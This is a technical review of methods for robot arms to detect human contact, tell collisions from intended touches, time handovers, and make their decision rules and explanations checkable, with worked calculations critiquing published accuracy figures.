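The assumption that errors are independent greatly affects the estimated rate of false alarms. In the 50-millisecond test, the network wrongly predicted a collision in 0.25% of the windows that contained none. If those errors were independent, at least four out of five predictions would be wrong about twice in 10 billion decisions. If the errors always occurred together, the rate would be one in 400. At 1,000 decisions per second, there would be one false alarm in roughly 1,500 hours in the first case and several every second in the second. The true rate lies between these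 two, and measuring it would require a long recording of ordinary work.

The paper's confidence values also depend on how common collisions are. Zhang and colleagues set the prior probability of a collision at 25%, roughly the share of collisions in their data, and calculated a confidence of 99% for a reported collision. If only one window in 10,000 contained a collision, and the five votes together provided no more evidence than one, the probability that a reported collision was real would be about 3%.

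One of the published numbers is also wrong. With a 72.5% chance that each prediction recognises a collision, the chance that at least four of five do so is:

0.725⁵ + 5 · 0.725⁴ · 0.275 = 0.58

The paper gives 0.87. The same kind of calculation for intended contacts gives 0.51, matching the paper. So by the researchers' method, a single round of voting 50 milliseconds after the start would identify little more than half of the contacts of either kind.

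### What the 99.6% measures

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the method detects and classifies collisions within 20 milliseconds, with an overall accuracy of 99.6%, though the two figures come from different evidence.

The researchers measured the accuracy on 242 collisions and 225 intended contacts from recordings they had not used to develop the classifier, feeding the signals through the detector in order, as if live. The detector identified 240 of the collisions and all 225 intended contacts, or 465 of 467 events. An event counted as correct if the detector identified it at any time before it ended, so the detector could take 150 milliseconds to identify a collision, or 350 to identify an intended contact, and still be counted as correct.

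The 20-millisecond figure comes from two plotted examples, one of each kind. The researchers write that most correct results came early in the contact, but they give no distribution of delays. The evidence supports the claim that the detector usually identifies a contact before it ends, sometimes within 20 milliseconds. It doesn't show that 99.6% of contacts meet the bench's 80-millisecond limit, and the results at 50 milliseconds suggest that many would not.

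The test also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In a live demonstration, the detector missed some weak contacts and collisions, and raised false alarms when the arm shook during vigorous movement. With two errors in 242 collisions, the true error rate could also be as high as about 2.6% at 95% confidence, above the bench's limit of 1%.

### Subtract the force the task should produce

Zhang's arm moved freely, so any external force came from a person. When the arm presses a part into the fixture, the detector also has to allow for the force of the task. Lippi and colleagues do this by learning what that force normally is:

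torque from person ≈ residual − torque expected from task

A seven-joint Kinova arm first carries out the task without anyone touching it. Five such runs were enough for wiping a table. The computer converts the residuals into forces and torques at the tool, then fits a Gaussian mixture to how they change over time. This model gives the expected force at each moment of the task. Because it describes force at the tool, it still applies if the arm does the same job in a different posture.

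After the subtraction, the remainder goes to the two networks described earlier, one that detects a person's touch and one that classifies it. The researchers trained both only on contacts made in free motion. A new task therefore needs a few undisturbed runs but no new collisions, which would save a lot of work at a bench where the parts change.

The arm's reaction also depends on where the person touches it. A deliberate push on the robot's hand changes the arm's path, while a push further up moves the elbow without changing the hand's path. After an accidental contact, the arm retreats until it is about 40 centimetres from the person. To find the point of contact, the system tracks the person's body with a depth camera, which may miss a person's hand behind a part.

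Franzel and colleagues' detector needs only one undisturbed run for comparison. At each moment, it compares 27 measurements (the position and orientation of the tool, the joint angles and torques, and the forces at the wrist) with their values at the same moment of that run. It raises each difference to the power 1.5 and adds the results. If the sum crosses a threshold, a support vector machine examines a 0.17-second window and classifies the event as a collision, an intended contact or no contact.

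The window provides 17 kinds of feature. Some resemble Zhang's, but two measure the work done at the joints and at the wrist, which indicates whether energy flows from the arm into its surroundings or the other way. This helps distinguish intended touch from collisions, because a person who guides an arm usually does work on it, while an arm that runs into someone does work on them.

Both groups tested their detectors on one person who had helped to record the training data and on four who had not:

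| Decision | Familiar person | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Lippi: is a person touching the arm? | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Lippi: intentional or accidental? | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Franzel: intended contact or collision? | 92.5% | 84.4% |

Lippi and colleagues scored every reading, including those at the start of a contact, while Franzel and colleagues scored each contact once, by its first classification. The rows are therefore not directly comparable, but scores drop by 5 to 8 points with new people in all three.

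In Franzel's test, each person made 20 intended contacts and staged 20 collisions while the arm moved a paint roller over a table. The lower score with new people came mostly from missed collisions. The researchers suggest that new people staged their collisions more cautiously because people naturally avoid hurting themselves. If so, the score partly reflects how realistically people staged the collisions. Real collisions might be easier to recognise, but these data can't confirm that.

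Comparison with a reference can fail when the timing of a task event shifts. Suppose the part normally reaches the fixture after 2 seconds and the force then jumps to 40 newtons. If the part arrives a tenth of a second early, the reference still shows no force, so the detector attributes all 40 newtons to a person. Franzel and colleagues reported a similar error. After a person's push had lifted the tool off an object, the classifier classified the impact of the tool coming down again as a collision.

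The same sensitivity could help with the trapped hand. Okabe and Honda's method can't distinguish a hand from a tight fit because it uses only the direction of the force. But at 10 millimetres per second, the part would touch a finger 15 millimetres thick 1.5 seconds before it should reach the fixture. A detector that accounts for when resistance should begin could react to this early force. Franzel and colleagues included hands clamped under the roller in their test but don't report those cases separately.

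Speed is the remaining problem. Lippi and colleagues report a delay of less than a second in their example, and Franzel's classifier needs a 170-millisecond window, but the bench allows 87 milliseconds for a trapped hand. But Franzel's first stage needs no window. The arm could therefore stop as soon as the force departs from the reference and classify the contact afterwards, since a needless pause of a fifth of a second does little harm.

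### When to let go of the part

During a handover, a wrong classification can make the robot drop the part. Leusmann, Felder and colleagues, in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, summarise earlier research on handovers between people, in which the receiver sets the timing and the giver is responsible for safety. At the bench, the robot is the giver, so that responsibility would fall to it.

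In *Identifying Multiple Interaction Events from Tactile Data during Robot-Human Object Transfer*, Davari, Hegedus and colleagues (2019) used pressure sensors on a three-fingered hand to distinguish whether the receiver was holding, bumping, pulling or pushing the object. Five students performed each action five times on each of three objects (a ball, a tube and a wooden block) in each of three hand orientations, which gave 900 samples.

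Simple statistics of the pressure signals worked badly. The best of them separated pulling from holding only 60% of the time. The researchers then turned to a "bag of words", a method that describes a signal by counting recurring patterns:

1. Take the change in pressure from one reading to the next, which removes constant effects such as the object's weight.
2. Cut the signals into overlapping snippets of seven readings, about a fifth of a second.
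3. Group similar snippets into ten typical shapes.
4. Count how often each shape occurs in half a second of signal, and give the ten counts to a support vector machine.

The classifier correctly labeled about 95% of the test samples when the researchers split the data at random. This result shows that touch sensors in the fingers can distinguish an accidental bump from a pull, which a single force threshold can't do reliably. But the students performed the actions on request, and the classifier uses half a second of signal, which is longer than the bench's 300-millisecond limit for detecting that a worker has taken the part.

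Handovers between people suggest another clue, the shift of the object's weight to the receiver. For *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, Khanna, Björkman and Smith had 13 pairs of people pass a baton 8,672 times. Sensors in the baton measured both people's grip and the force between them. In every pair, the receiver's grip on average became stronger than the giver's before the weight shifted. The researchers conclude that a robot can safely start to let go once the weight has shifted.

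That conclusion holds for the pinch grip they asked people to use. A hand that lifts an object from below can take its weight without gripping it. This may be why the weight-based rule did so badly when Li and colleagues tested it with more varied objects.

The baton study also shows why a fixed pulling force is a poor threshold for release. People pulled harder on a 1.8-kilogram baton than on a 0.8-kilogram one, though not in proportion to the weight. They also pulled harder when the giver's eyes were closed, because the giver took longer to let go. A robot without a camera is in a similar position to that giver, so its designers should expect longer transfers and stronger pulls.

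The same researchers trained an LSTM to decide when to release an object, using the last 0.83 seconds of force and torque. They labelled a window as "release" if it ended in the quarter-second before the receiver's grip overtook the giver's. When 20 people took objects from a Baxter robot, 95% ranked this method as the most natural, ahead of rules based on pull and weight. However, this ranking doesn't show that people had a firm grasp when the robot let go.

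Li and colleagues probed the grasp, which gives more direct evidence. Stanford University describes a similar invention that bases the decision on the estimated stiffness of the person's grip.

A test of any release rule should include trials in which the robot should keep its grip, because otherwise a gripper that always opened at first touch could get a perfect score. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) describes such a test for a humanoid that learned to hand over packages using cameras and fingertip sensors. Ten people took part in trials where the robot should release the package and in others designed to provoke a premature release.

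The shape of the gripper can provide a safeguard against drops. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, the robot's gripper opened automatically after ten seconds, but its large base kept the object from falling. At the bench, a ledge under the part could do the same, regardless of the classifier's output.

### Person or object

During an insertion, the arm could also try to identify what it has touched. Hehli and colleagues (2025) did this with joint signals alone, and their classifier's errors in live tests were mostly safe. It recognised all 30 contacts with a dummy arm. It mistook two of the 60 contacts with plastic and aluminium for the dummy arm, and confused the two materials in six others.

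Thirty correct results are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a detector that missed one person in ten would still have about a 4% chance of getting all thirty right. The test also used the same movements as the training, and all the failures to recognise plastic came from two of the five movements. The classifier may have learned to recognise the softness of the dummy, in which case it could miss harder parts of the body, such as a knuckle caught between a workpiece and a fixture. Hehli and colleagues warn that many parts of the human body are rather hard.

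Recognizing that a contact is with a person also doesn't show what the person intends. A worker's hand on the gripper might be guiding it, taking the part or trying to get free. If the hand is trapped, recognizing human contact would be enough to justify the robot backing off, if the classifier were fast enough.

### Move the detector to another arm

A factory with 50 benches would like to train one detector and copy it to every arm. Rezayati, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Improving safety in physical human-robot collaboration via deep metric learning*, tested this with two Franka Panda arms of the same model. Their network reads 140 milliseconds of joint signals and learns to place similar contacts close together in an abstract space. Training uses three recordings at a time: a reference, another of the same kind and one of a different kind. The penalty is:

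penalty = max(*d*same − *d*different + margin, 0)

Here *d*same and *d*different are the distances from the reference to the other two points. If a guiding push lies 2 units from another push and 2.5 from a collision, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 0.5. Training moves the points until the collision is at least 1 unit farther away than the other push.

On recorded data, this network was 98.6% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Live results were much worse:

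| Test | Contacts detected | Intended touches read as collisions | Collisions read as intended touches | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm used for training | 30 of 30 | 6 of 19 | 1 of 11 | 77% |
| Second arm, no retraining | 64 of 64 | 17 of 34 | 13 of 30 | 53% |

Contact detection carried over perfectly to the second arm in this small test, with no false alarms on either arm. But the detector classified contacts on the second arm little better than chance, and it would have made the arm yield in 13 of 30 collisions. Rezayati and colleagues attribute the drop in classification performance to differences in calibration, sensor noise and the path of the arm.

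Two methods from 2025 offer partial remedies. The continuous wavelet network transfers between joints, but it was designed to detect collisions, not to tell them from intended touch. The spectrograms that Song and colleagues used still worked in a new arm posture. Frequency content may therefore transfer better than raw torque, although a new posture is a smaller change than a new arm.

Until someone has tested the classifier on each arm, it is safer to copy only contact detection and have the arm stop at every unexpected touch. Workers would be unable to guide the arm by hand until then, but a misclassified collision could no longer make it yield when it should back off.

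## Make the decision rule readable

When Rezayati and colleagues copied their classifier to a second arm, it mistook 13 of 30 collisions for intended touches. Nobody could have found that weakness by reading the network's weights, but a reviewer can look for such mistakes in a readable rule before anyone works beside the arm. Engineers can choose from several kinds of readable rule, each of which becomes hard to read or fails in a different way.

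### Thresholds on physical quantities

The simplest rule compares a measured quantity with a threshold, as in "release above 1 newton". Training, if there is any, sets only the threshold. A reviewer sees a quantity with a unit and can question whether the threshold is right. But a single threshold ignores how the force changed over time.

In 2019, Humm and van der Meer, in *Detecting Domain-specific Events based on Robot Sensor Data*, wrote a threshold rule that takes account of shape. A KUKA LBR iiwa arm pressed electrical components such as fuses onto a rail. When a component snaps in, the force rises sharply and then drops. Their program looks for this pattern in three steps:

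1. Average the force over the last 25 to 35 milliseconds to reduce noise.
2. Start a new segment whenever the force switches between rising and falling, and replace each segment with a straight line.
3. Report a snap if three successive lines have slopes below −0.03, above 0.03 and below −0.03.

An expert chose the value 0.03 based on the expected change in force. The researchers tested the rule on three sets of 60 recordings, each with 40 successful assemblies and 20 failures. The rule was right for 96.7%, 98.3% and 86.7% of the recordings in the three sets.

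For the third set, the published counts are 2 missed snaps and 6 false reports, which would mean the set had 36 successes and 24 failures. These counts are probably swapped. If so, the rule missed 9 of 120 snaps overall, far more than the bench's limit of 1 in 100, and reported a snap in 2 of 60 failed assemblies.

The rule also shows that detection is delayed. A segment ends only when the force changes direction, so the program can't report a snap until the final drop is over. Humm and van der Meer considered a one-second delay acceptable for their task, but the bench allows only 50 milliseconds.

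A program can also search for such rules. Appetito, Medvet and Gulisano (2025) evolve explicit event rules from examples so that experts can understand and refine them. Their initial study tracked user access, so it provides no evidence about contact forces.

### Linear models and short trees

A linear model multiplies each named feature by a learned weight and adds the results. Suppose training produced this rule for telling a collision from a guiding push (the numbers are invented):

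score = 4 · (share of signal energy above 10 Hz) + 0.005 · (force rise in N/s) − 4

A positive score means "collision". A sharp knock with 70% of its energy above 10 hertz and force rising at 1,000 newtons per second scores 3.8. A guiding push with 10% of its energy above 10 hertz and force rising at 400 newtons per second scores −1.6.

A reviewer who remembers the fixture can test a third case, in which the arm presses a hand against it at 5 millimetres per second and the force rises by 375 newtons per second. If 5% of the energy is above 10 hertz, the score is −1.9, so the rule would classify the trapped hand as a guiding push.

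This kind of check becomes harder as the number of features grows. The linear model that Zhang and colleagues tested needed 36 features and was still about four points less accurate than their network. When two features carry nearly the same information, training may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, so that neither weight means much by itself.

A decision tree applies one test at a time, such as whether the force is above 30 newtons, and the result determines the next test. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a tree to choose a robot's next skill. Each test concerns a single named concept, and the results along the path explain the choice. A reviewer can change one concept and recompute the decision.

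Size and unreliable concepts can limit what a reviewer learns from a tree. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to check by hand. *ConceptTree* also learns its concepts from data, so a concept called "part held" might not track whether the robot is holding the part. If it doesn't, the questions would still read sensibly, but the robot would act on wrong answers.

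### Rules extracted from a forest

Engineers can also train an opaque model and extract a short list of rules from it. Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) did this for a six-joint UR5 arm in *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*. Their system predicts from the joint angles whether the arm would overlap with a known object in a fixed workspace. Despite the title, it doesn't sense contact, so it belongs to the planning stage and can't account for a worker who leans into the arm's path.

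The researchers posed a simulated arm in 300,000 random positions and recorded which ones collided. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on half of them. Each path through a tree is a candidate rule. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights then reduced the candidates to 23 rules, which fit on a page. One of them is:

IF *q*2 < −90° AND *q*3 > 45° THEN in collision (weight 0.83)

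Here *q*2 and *q*3 are the shoulder and elbow angles. An engineer can check the rule against the workspace layout, where these angles bring the upper arm into an obstacle behind the robot.

The 23 rules are fast, at about 4 microseconds per position, but much less accurate than the forest. Where they catch most collisions, their precision is about 0.67, so about one warning in three is false. The test set had roughly equal numbers of free and colliding positions, so the rules must wrongly flag close to half of the free ones. This loss of accuracy is larger than the "modest" drop Jafarian and colleagues describe.

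Missed collisions cluster where the arm passes close to an object. The researchers advise confirming every planned path with a physics simulation. It is unclear how the 23 weights combine into a decision, which a reviewer would need to know before treating any single rule as the reason for a warning. The researchers have not yet tested whether safety engineers can use the list.

### Shapelets

A *shapelet* is a short piece of recorded signal whose shape indicates an event. In *Multidimensional Time Series Shapelets Reliably Detect and Classify Contact Events*, Stelter, Bartels and Beetz (2018) used shapelets to detect contact events while a robot arm wiped a table with a sponge. A sensor at the wrist measured force in three directions. A reviewer can plot a shapelet and see the curve that the detector matches against the signal.

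To compare a shapelet with an equally long piece of signal, the detector first normalizes both. It subtracts the mean from each reading and divides by the standard deviation:

*z*[*i*] = (*x*[*i*] − mean) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is below a set floor, the detector subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The distance between the two pieces is the average absolute difference between their normalized readings across all the force directions the shapelet uses. The *best match distance* is the smallest distance at any position in the recording.

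Take the shapelet (0, 0, 4, 4), in newtons, and a floor of 0.325, the value used in the main test:

| Piece of signal | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 4, 4), the shapelet | 2 | 2 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | – |
| (1, 1, 9, 9) | 5 | 4 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 2, 2, 4) | 2 | 1.41 | (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41) | 0.71 |
| (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2, below the floor | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 |

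The standard deviations here use a divisor of four, the number of readings, rather than three. For (0, 2, 2, 4), the differences are 0.41, 1, 1 and 0.41, which average 0.71. The signal rises as much as the shapelet, but gradually instead of in one step.

The last row shows that without the floor, a flicker of 0.4 newtons would match the shapelet perfectly. Stelter and colleagues set the floor using the largest standard deviation they found in recordings where the gripper touched nothing.

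The training labels list only which events occurred in each wiping episode, not when. A robot can hardly mark the exact start of an event it hasn't yet learned to recognise, as Stelter explains in *Event-Aware Execution of Robotic Wiping Actions using Classification of Task-Specific Force Profiles* (2017), his master's thesis.

For each kind of event, the program takes episodes that contain it and cuts out candidate shapelets centred on peaks and dips in the force or its rate of change. It groups similar candidates and keeps one real example from each group. In one test this reduced 5.8 million candidates to about 2,000, and training took 28 seconds.

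**Threshold.** For each candidate, the program calculates the best match distance to every episode. Episodes with the event should give small distances and the others large ones. The program fits a smooth curve to each group, *f*₁ for episodes with the event and *f*₀ for those without, and estimates the probability that an episode at distance *d* contains the event:

P(event | *d*) = *p*₁ · *f*₁(*d*) / (*p*₁ · *f*₁(*d*) + *p*₀ · *f*₀(*d*))

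Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of episodes with and without the event. The threshold is the distance at which this probability is 50%. If several distances meet this condition, the program picks the one that best separates the two groups. It chooses among the candidate shapelets the same way.

A 50% threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Where a miss is much worse, the engineer should choose a larger distance threshold.

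**Sliding detection.** The detector slides the shapelet along the signal one reading at a time. Suppose the force readings are 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 and the threshold is 0.5. The distances at the five positions are 1, 0.79, 0, 0.79 and 1, so the detector reports one event, at the middle position. When several neighbouring positions fall below the threshold, it reports only the closest match.

Because the signal is normalized, the shapelet would match a jump from 0 to 400 newtons just as well as a jump from 0 to 4. Removing the normalization wouldn't help, because differences in offset and scale would then dominate the comparison, and a heavier part could make a familiar shape hard to recognize. The bench therefore needs a separate force limit on the unnormalized signal, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand.

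### 460 wiping episodes

Stelter and colleagues recorded 460 episodes, or 93 minutes of wiping, and labelled ten kinds of event. They trained the detectors on nine-tenths of the data and tested them on the rest, ten times over. Averaged over the ten kinds, precision (the share of reports that were right) was 97.5%, and recall (the share of events that the detectors found) was 99.3%. These are six of the ten:

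| Event | Occurrences | Precision | Recall | Average timing difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe starts | 370 | 96.6% | 100% | 0.26 s |
| Wipe ends | 360 | 99.4% | 100% | 0.12 s |
| Sponge hits a movable box | 70 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.06 s |
| Sponge crosses a fixed screw | 160 | 100% | 98.1% | 0.06 s |
| Sponge stops sliding along the left of a fixed box | 30 | 85.7% | 100% | 0.10 s |
| Force slowly increases | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 s |

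These are strong results for detectors trained without event times. But the precision figures imply roughly 22 false reports in 93 minutes, or about 14 an hour, while the limit for the bench is one false "part is seated" report in ten hours. The test was also lenient about timing, counting a report as correct if it came within one shapelet length of the true event, which could be up to two seconds.

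The timing difference in the table is between the labelled time and the middle of the matching signal. The detector can't complete the match until the second half of the signal has arrived, so this difference is not the detection delay.

The researchers reduced the data to 25 readings per second, one every 40 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond impact, like the one in Haddadin's crash test, can fall entirely between two readings. The force on a trapped hand rises by 30 newtons from one reading to the next. The program's shortest candidate shapelets were about 17 readings long, or two-thirds of a second, which is too long to meet even the 300-millisecond limit for a worker taking a part.

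This sampling rate suits task events that the robot can wait to detect. At the bench, a force cap could stop the pressing at once, and a shapelet detector could then confirm that the part is seated before the gripper opens.

The plotted shapelets let a reviewer check whether each detector has learned the intended event. The shapelet for the start of a wipe shows the table pushing back on the sponge, as it should. The one for slowly increasing force also contains the end of a wipe, so its detector may partly be recognising a different event.

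A learned detector can confuse events that always occur together in its training data. The program had trouble separating the start of a wipe from its end until the researchers cut a recording in half and added both halves to the data. At the bench, a detector would have the same trouble separating "part touches the fixture" from "part is seated."

Stelter and colleagues also tested the method only on straight wipes at 0.46 to 0.55 metres per second and did not investigate changes in friction. Adding signals greatly increases the computation, because the program tries every combination of them. Three force directions give 7 combinations, while seven joint torques give 127.

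### Temporal-logic rules

A shapelet stores an example of an event, while a *temporal-logic* rule describes in symbols what the signal must do and when. In the usual definition, given in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), the basic statements are inequalities such as "force ≥ 30". The rule joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which refer to a time interval.

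Each rule also has a *robustness* score, which is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if the signal violates it. Take the rule "for the next 0.1 seconds, the force is always below 60 newtons". If the readings are 20, 45 and 50 newtons, they fall below the limit by margins of 40, 15 and 10, and the score is the smallest margin, 10. If the last reading were 70, the score would be −10. If the rule said "eventually" instead of "always", the score would be the largest margin.

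A program learns a rule from labeled signals by searching for a formula that the desired signals satisfy and the others violate. It must find both the formula's structure and its numerical values. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) deals with many kinds of signal at once, which a detector for several events would need.

Learned formulas can be hard to follow. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one from earlier research. Under this formula, if *z* stays below 1.69 from step 470 to 491, the speed *v*y must stay at or above 3.31 from step 473 to 490. Otherwise, *y* must drop below 10.54 at some point from step 473 to 491. Every term has a precise meaning, but a reviewer can't tell why the limit is 1.69 or what would go wrong at 1.75.

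Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check temporal-logic rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person decided whether each of 30 rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or was impossible to follow. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules in the study were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been correct about 50% of the time.

People tended to accept bad rules, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat, but translating the symbols into English or drawing the rule as a tree made no significant difference. Participants had to imagine every plan that a rule permits, which is harder than checking a rule against a recorded force curve, so the results may not apply to event detectors. But the researchers also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable, and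 none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) recruited 25 people with a science or engineering background and found that participants understood rules better and faster when the rules had a hierarchical structure. However, the analysis left out participants who did badly on the objective questions, so it doesn't show how well the format would work for everyone.

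Misreading a rule matters because a program will enforce whatever rule it receives. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about temporal logic, points out that nothing protects a user who misunderstands a rule they wrote.

### Find the fault in a rule

Here is a rule that an engineer might write, or a program might learn, for "part is seated" at the bench:

> If the pressing force exceeds 30 newtons during an insertion and then falls by at least 15 newtons within 50 milliseconds, the robot stops pressing and opens the gripper.

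It fits a normal snap. To find a fault, the reviewer goes through the other events at the bench and looks for one that would meet every condition. Suppose the part catches a worker's finger. At 750 newtons per second, the force passes 30 newtons after 40 milliseconds. The worker pulls the finger free at 60 newtons, and the force drops to nearly zero:

| Condition | Part snaps in | Worker pulls a finger free |
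|---|---|---|
| The arm is inserting a part | Yes | Yes |
| The force exceeds 30 N | Yes, 45 N | Yes, 60 N |
| The force falls by at least 15 N within 50 ms | Yes, to 20 N | Yes, to almost 0 N |
| *Proposed:* the part is within 0.5 mm of full depth | Yes | No, about 14 mm short |

With the original three conditions, the gripper would open and drop the part near the hand that had just escaped. Requiring the part to be near full depth prevents this, because a finger would have held the part well above the seat.

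Rereading the rule shows that it doesn't cover a finger that stays trapped. In that case the force never falls, so the rule never applies and the arm keeps pressing. Adjusting the 30 or the 15 wouldn't fix this. The bench needs a separate rule that stops the arm and backs it off when the force gets too high or rises too early in the insertion.

The reviewer found both faults without recording anyone's finger in the fixture. But the method depends on the reviewer thinking of the right event. A reviewer who considered only normal insertions would probably approve the original rule.

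### Explanations added afterwards

An engineer who prefers a neural network can add *post-hoc explanations*, which usually score how much each input mattered to a single decision.

A basic *saliency map* measures how much the network's output would change if each input changed slightly. If a small change in the torque at joint 4 would greatly alter the collision score, joint 4 appears bright on the map.

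*SHAP* borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For example, a network might report a collision only if the torques at joints 2 and 4 are both high. Adding the first of these joints leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each joint comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

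Calculating SHAP scores exactly means considering every combination of inputs. The network of Hehli and colleagues reads 840 numbers, which gives 2⁸⁴⁰ combinations, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the scores from a sample or use a shortcut. It also has to substitute other values for the readings left out of each combination, and the resulting signal may be one that no real arm would produce.

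### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network used. Researchers can test this by creating signals in which they know where the useful information is.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 such datasets in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. In most, each example had 50 signals over 50 time steps, and the researchers hid the information in a known part of that grid. They trained several kinds of network, kept those over 95% accurate, and applied saliency methods and versions of SHAP to them.

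The explanations often identified the right time step but not the right signal. If one signal mattered at a time step, the methods tended to highlight almost all the signals at that step. In many cases the explanations were little better than a random ranking. For a robot arm, such an explanation might show when the network detected a collision but not which joint's signal revealed it.

Ismail and colleagues improved the maps substantially by first hiding one time step at a time to find the important moments, and then hiding one signal at a time within those moments.

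Later comparisons also found problems. *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) notes that different methods give different results on the same task. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on six measures of quality and found none consistently best. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) found flaws in the consistency and robustness of saliency maps.

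With real recordings, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers usually check explanations with a *deletion test*. They replace the highest-ranked readings and see whether the network's confidence falls more than when they replace the lowest-ranked ones.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) checked the deletion test on artificial signals containing a pattern planted at a known location. Each dataset had two classes, which differed in the strength or length of the pattern. Judged by the known location, explanations were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets. The deletion test gave better scores to explanations for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two measures was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29.

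The deletion test may still be right despite the disagreement. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may use only the edge of a pattern, in which case an explanation that highlights the edge is faithful but scores badly against the full pattern. Either way, when an explanation passes a deletion test, an engineer can't assume it has found the part of the signal that distinguishes a collision from a push.

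Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided this difficulty by measuring what the model itself used. They turned outlines of artificial birds into one-dimensional signals, removed one body part at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. They then compared each explanation with these measurements:

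| Method | Overlap with true importance (1 is perfect) | Ranking score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides random stretches of signal | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model near one example | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| SHAP over windows of time | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Kernel SHAP, one time step at a time | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treats every time step as independent, and that their small set of reference signals may also have hurt it. The result is therefore evidence against this way of using SHAP more than against SHAP in general. The model was also weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, but the test measured what the model used, regardless of whether its answer was right.

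Other recent work is more favourable. *TIMING* (2025) argues that earlier tests undervalued methods that distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. Using new measures, it found that integrated gradients, an older saliency method, performed very well. *TempShap* (2026), a version of SHAP for forecasting, recovered signals its developers had planted. But *AnchorMoE* (2026), which proposes a classifier that is interpretable by design, found that basic gradient methods did as badly as random rankings or worse on some artificial datasets.

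*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that explanations clearly beat random rankings across 30 series, but that individual series could differ greatly from the average. After an accident, an investigator who wants to know why the arm failed to detect a trapped hand needs a faithful explanation of that decision, which a good average can't guarantee.

To test an explanation method, an engineer can add a small artificial pulse to joint 4's signal in every collision recording, remove other clues to the collision, and train a copy of the bench's network on the result. If the explanations for that copy don't highlight joint 4 at the time of the pulse, the engineer has little reason to trust the method on real collisions.

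## Judge what a readable rule adds to safety

An explanation added afterwards may be wrong, and an engineer can avoid this problem by using a readable model from the start. Rudin (2018) made an influential case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mostly with examples from criminal justice and medicine.

Rudin argues that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which decisions those are. When something goes wrong, the engineer has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

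Rudin disputes the usual reason for accepting a black box, which is that it is more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In another project, on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models then helped the team find faults in the data, and its most accurate final models were simple.

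Rudin also suggests why accurate, readable models might be common. Many models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and a large, varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a plausibility argument, and she acknowledges that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

### Accuracy on contact data

Results on contact data partly support Rudin's argument. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear support vector machine did about as well as a neural network, whether the models used all the hand-designed features or only the 36 chosen for live use. But they did not test networks that learn from raw signals, partly because such networks are hard to explain.

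But a linear model with 36 features isn't readable in practice. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. With 12 features from a single joint, the linear machine was about ten points less accurate than the 36-feature network. Twelve features from several joints might have done better, but the researchers didn't test that.

Rudin's method for learning small rules makes the trade-off explicit. The program minimises:

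share of examples misclassified + *λ* · number of conditions

If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds only conditions that lower the error by at least one percentage point. This could be dangerous at the bench. If trapped hands make up 0.5% of the training examples, a condition that detects all of them lowers the error by only half a point, so the program leaves it out. The engineer has to give those examples more weight.

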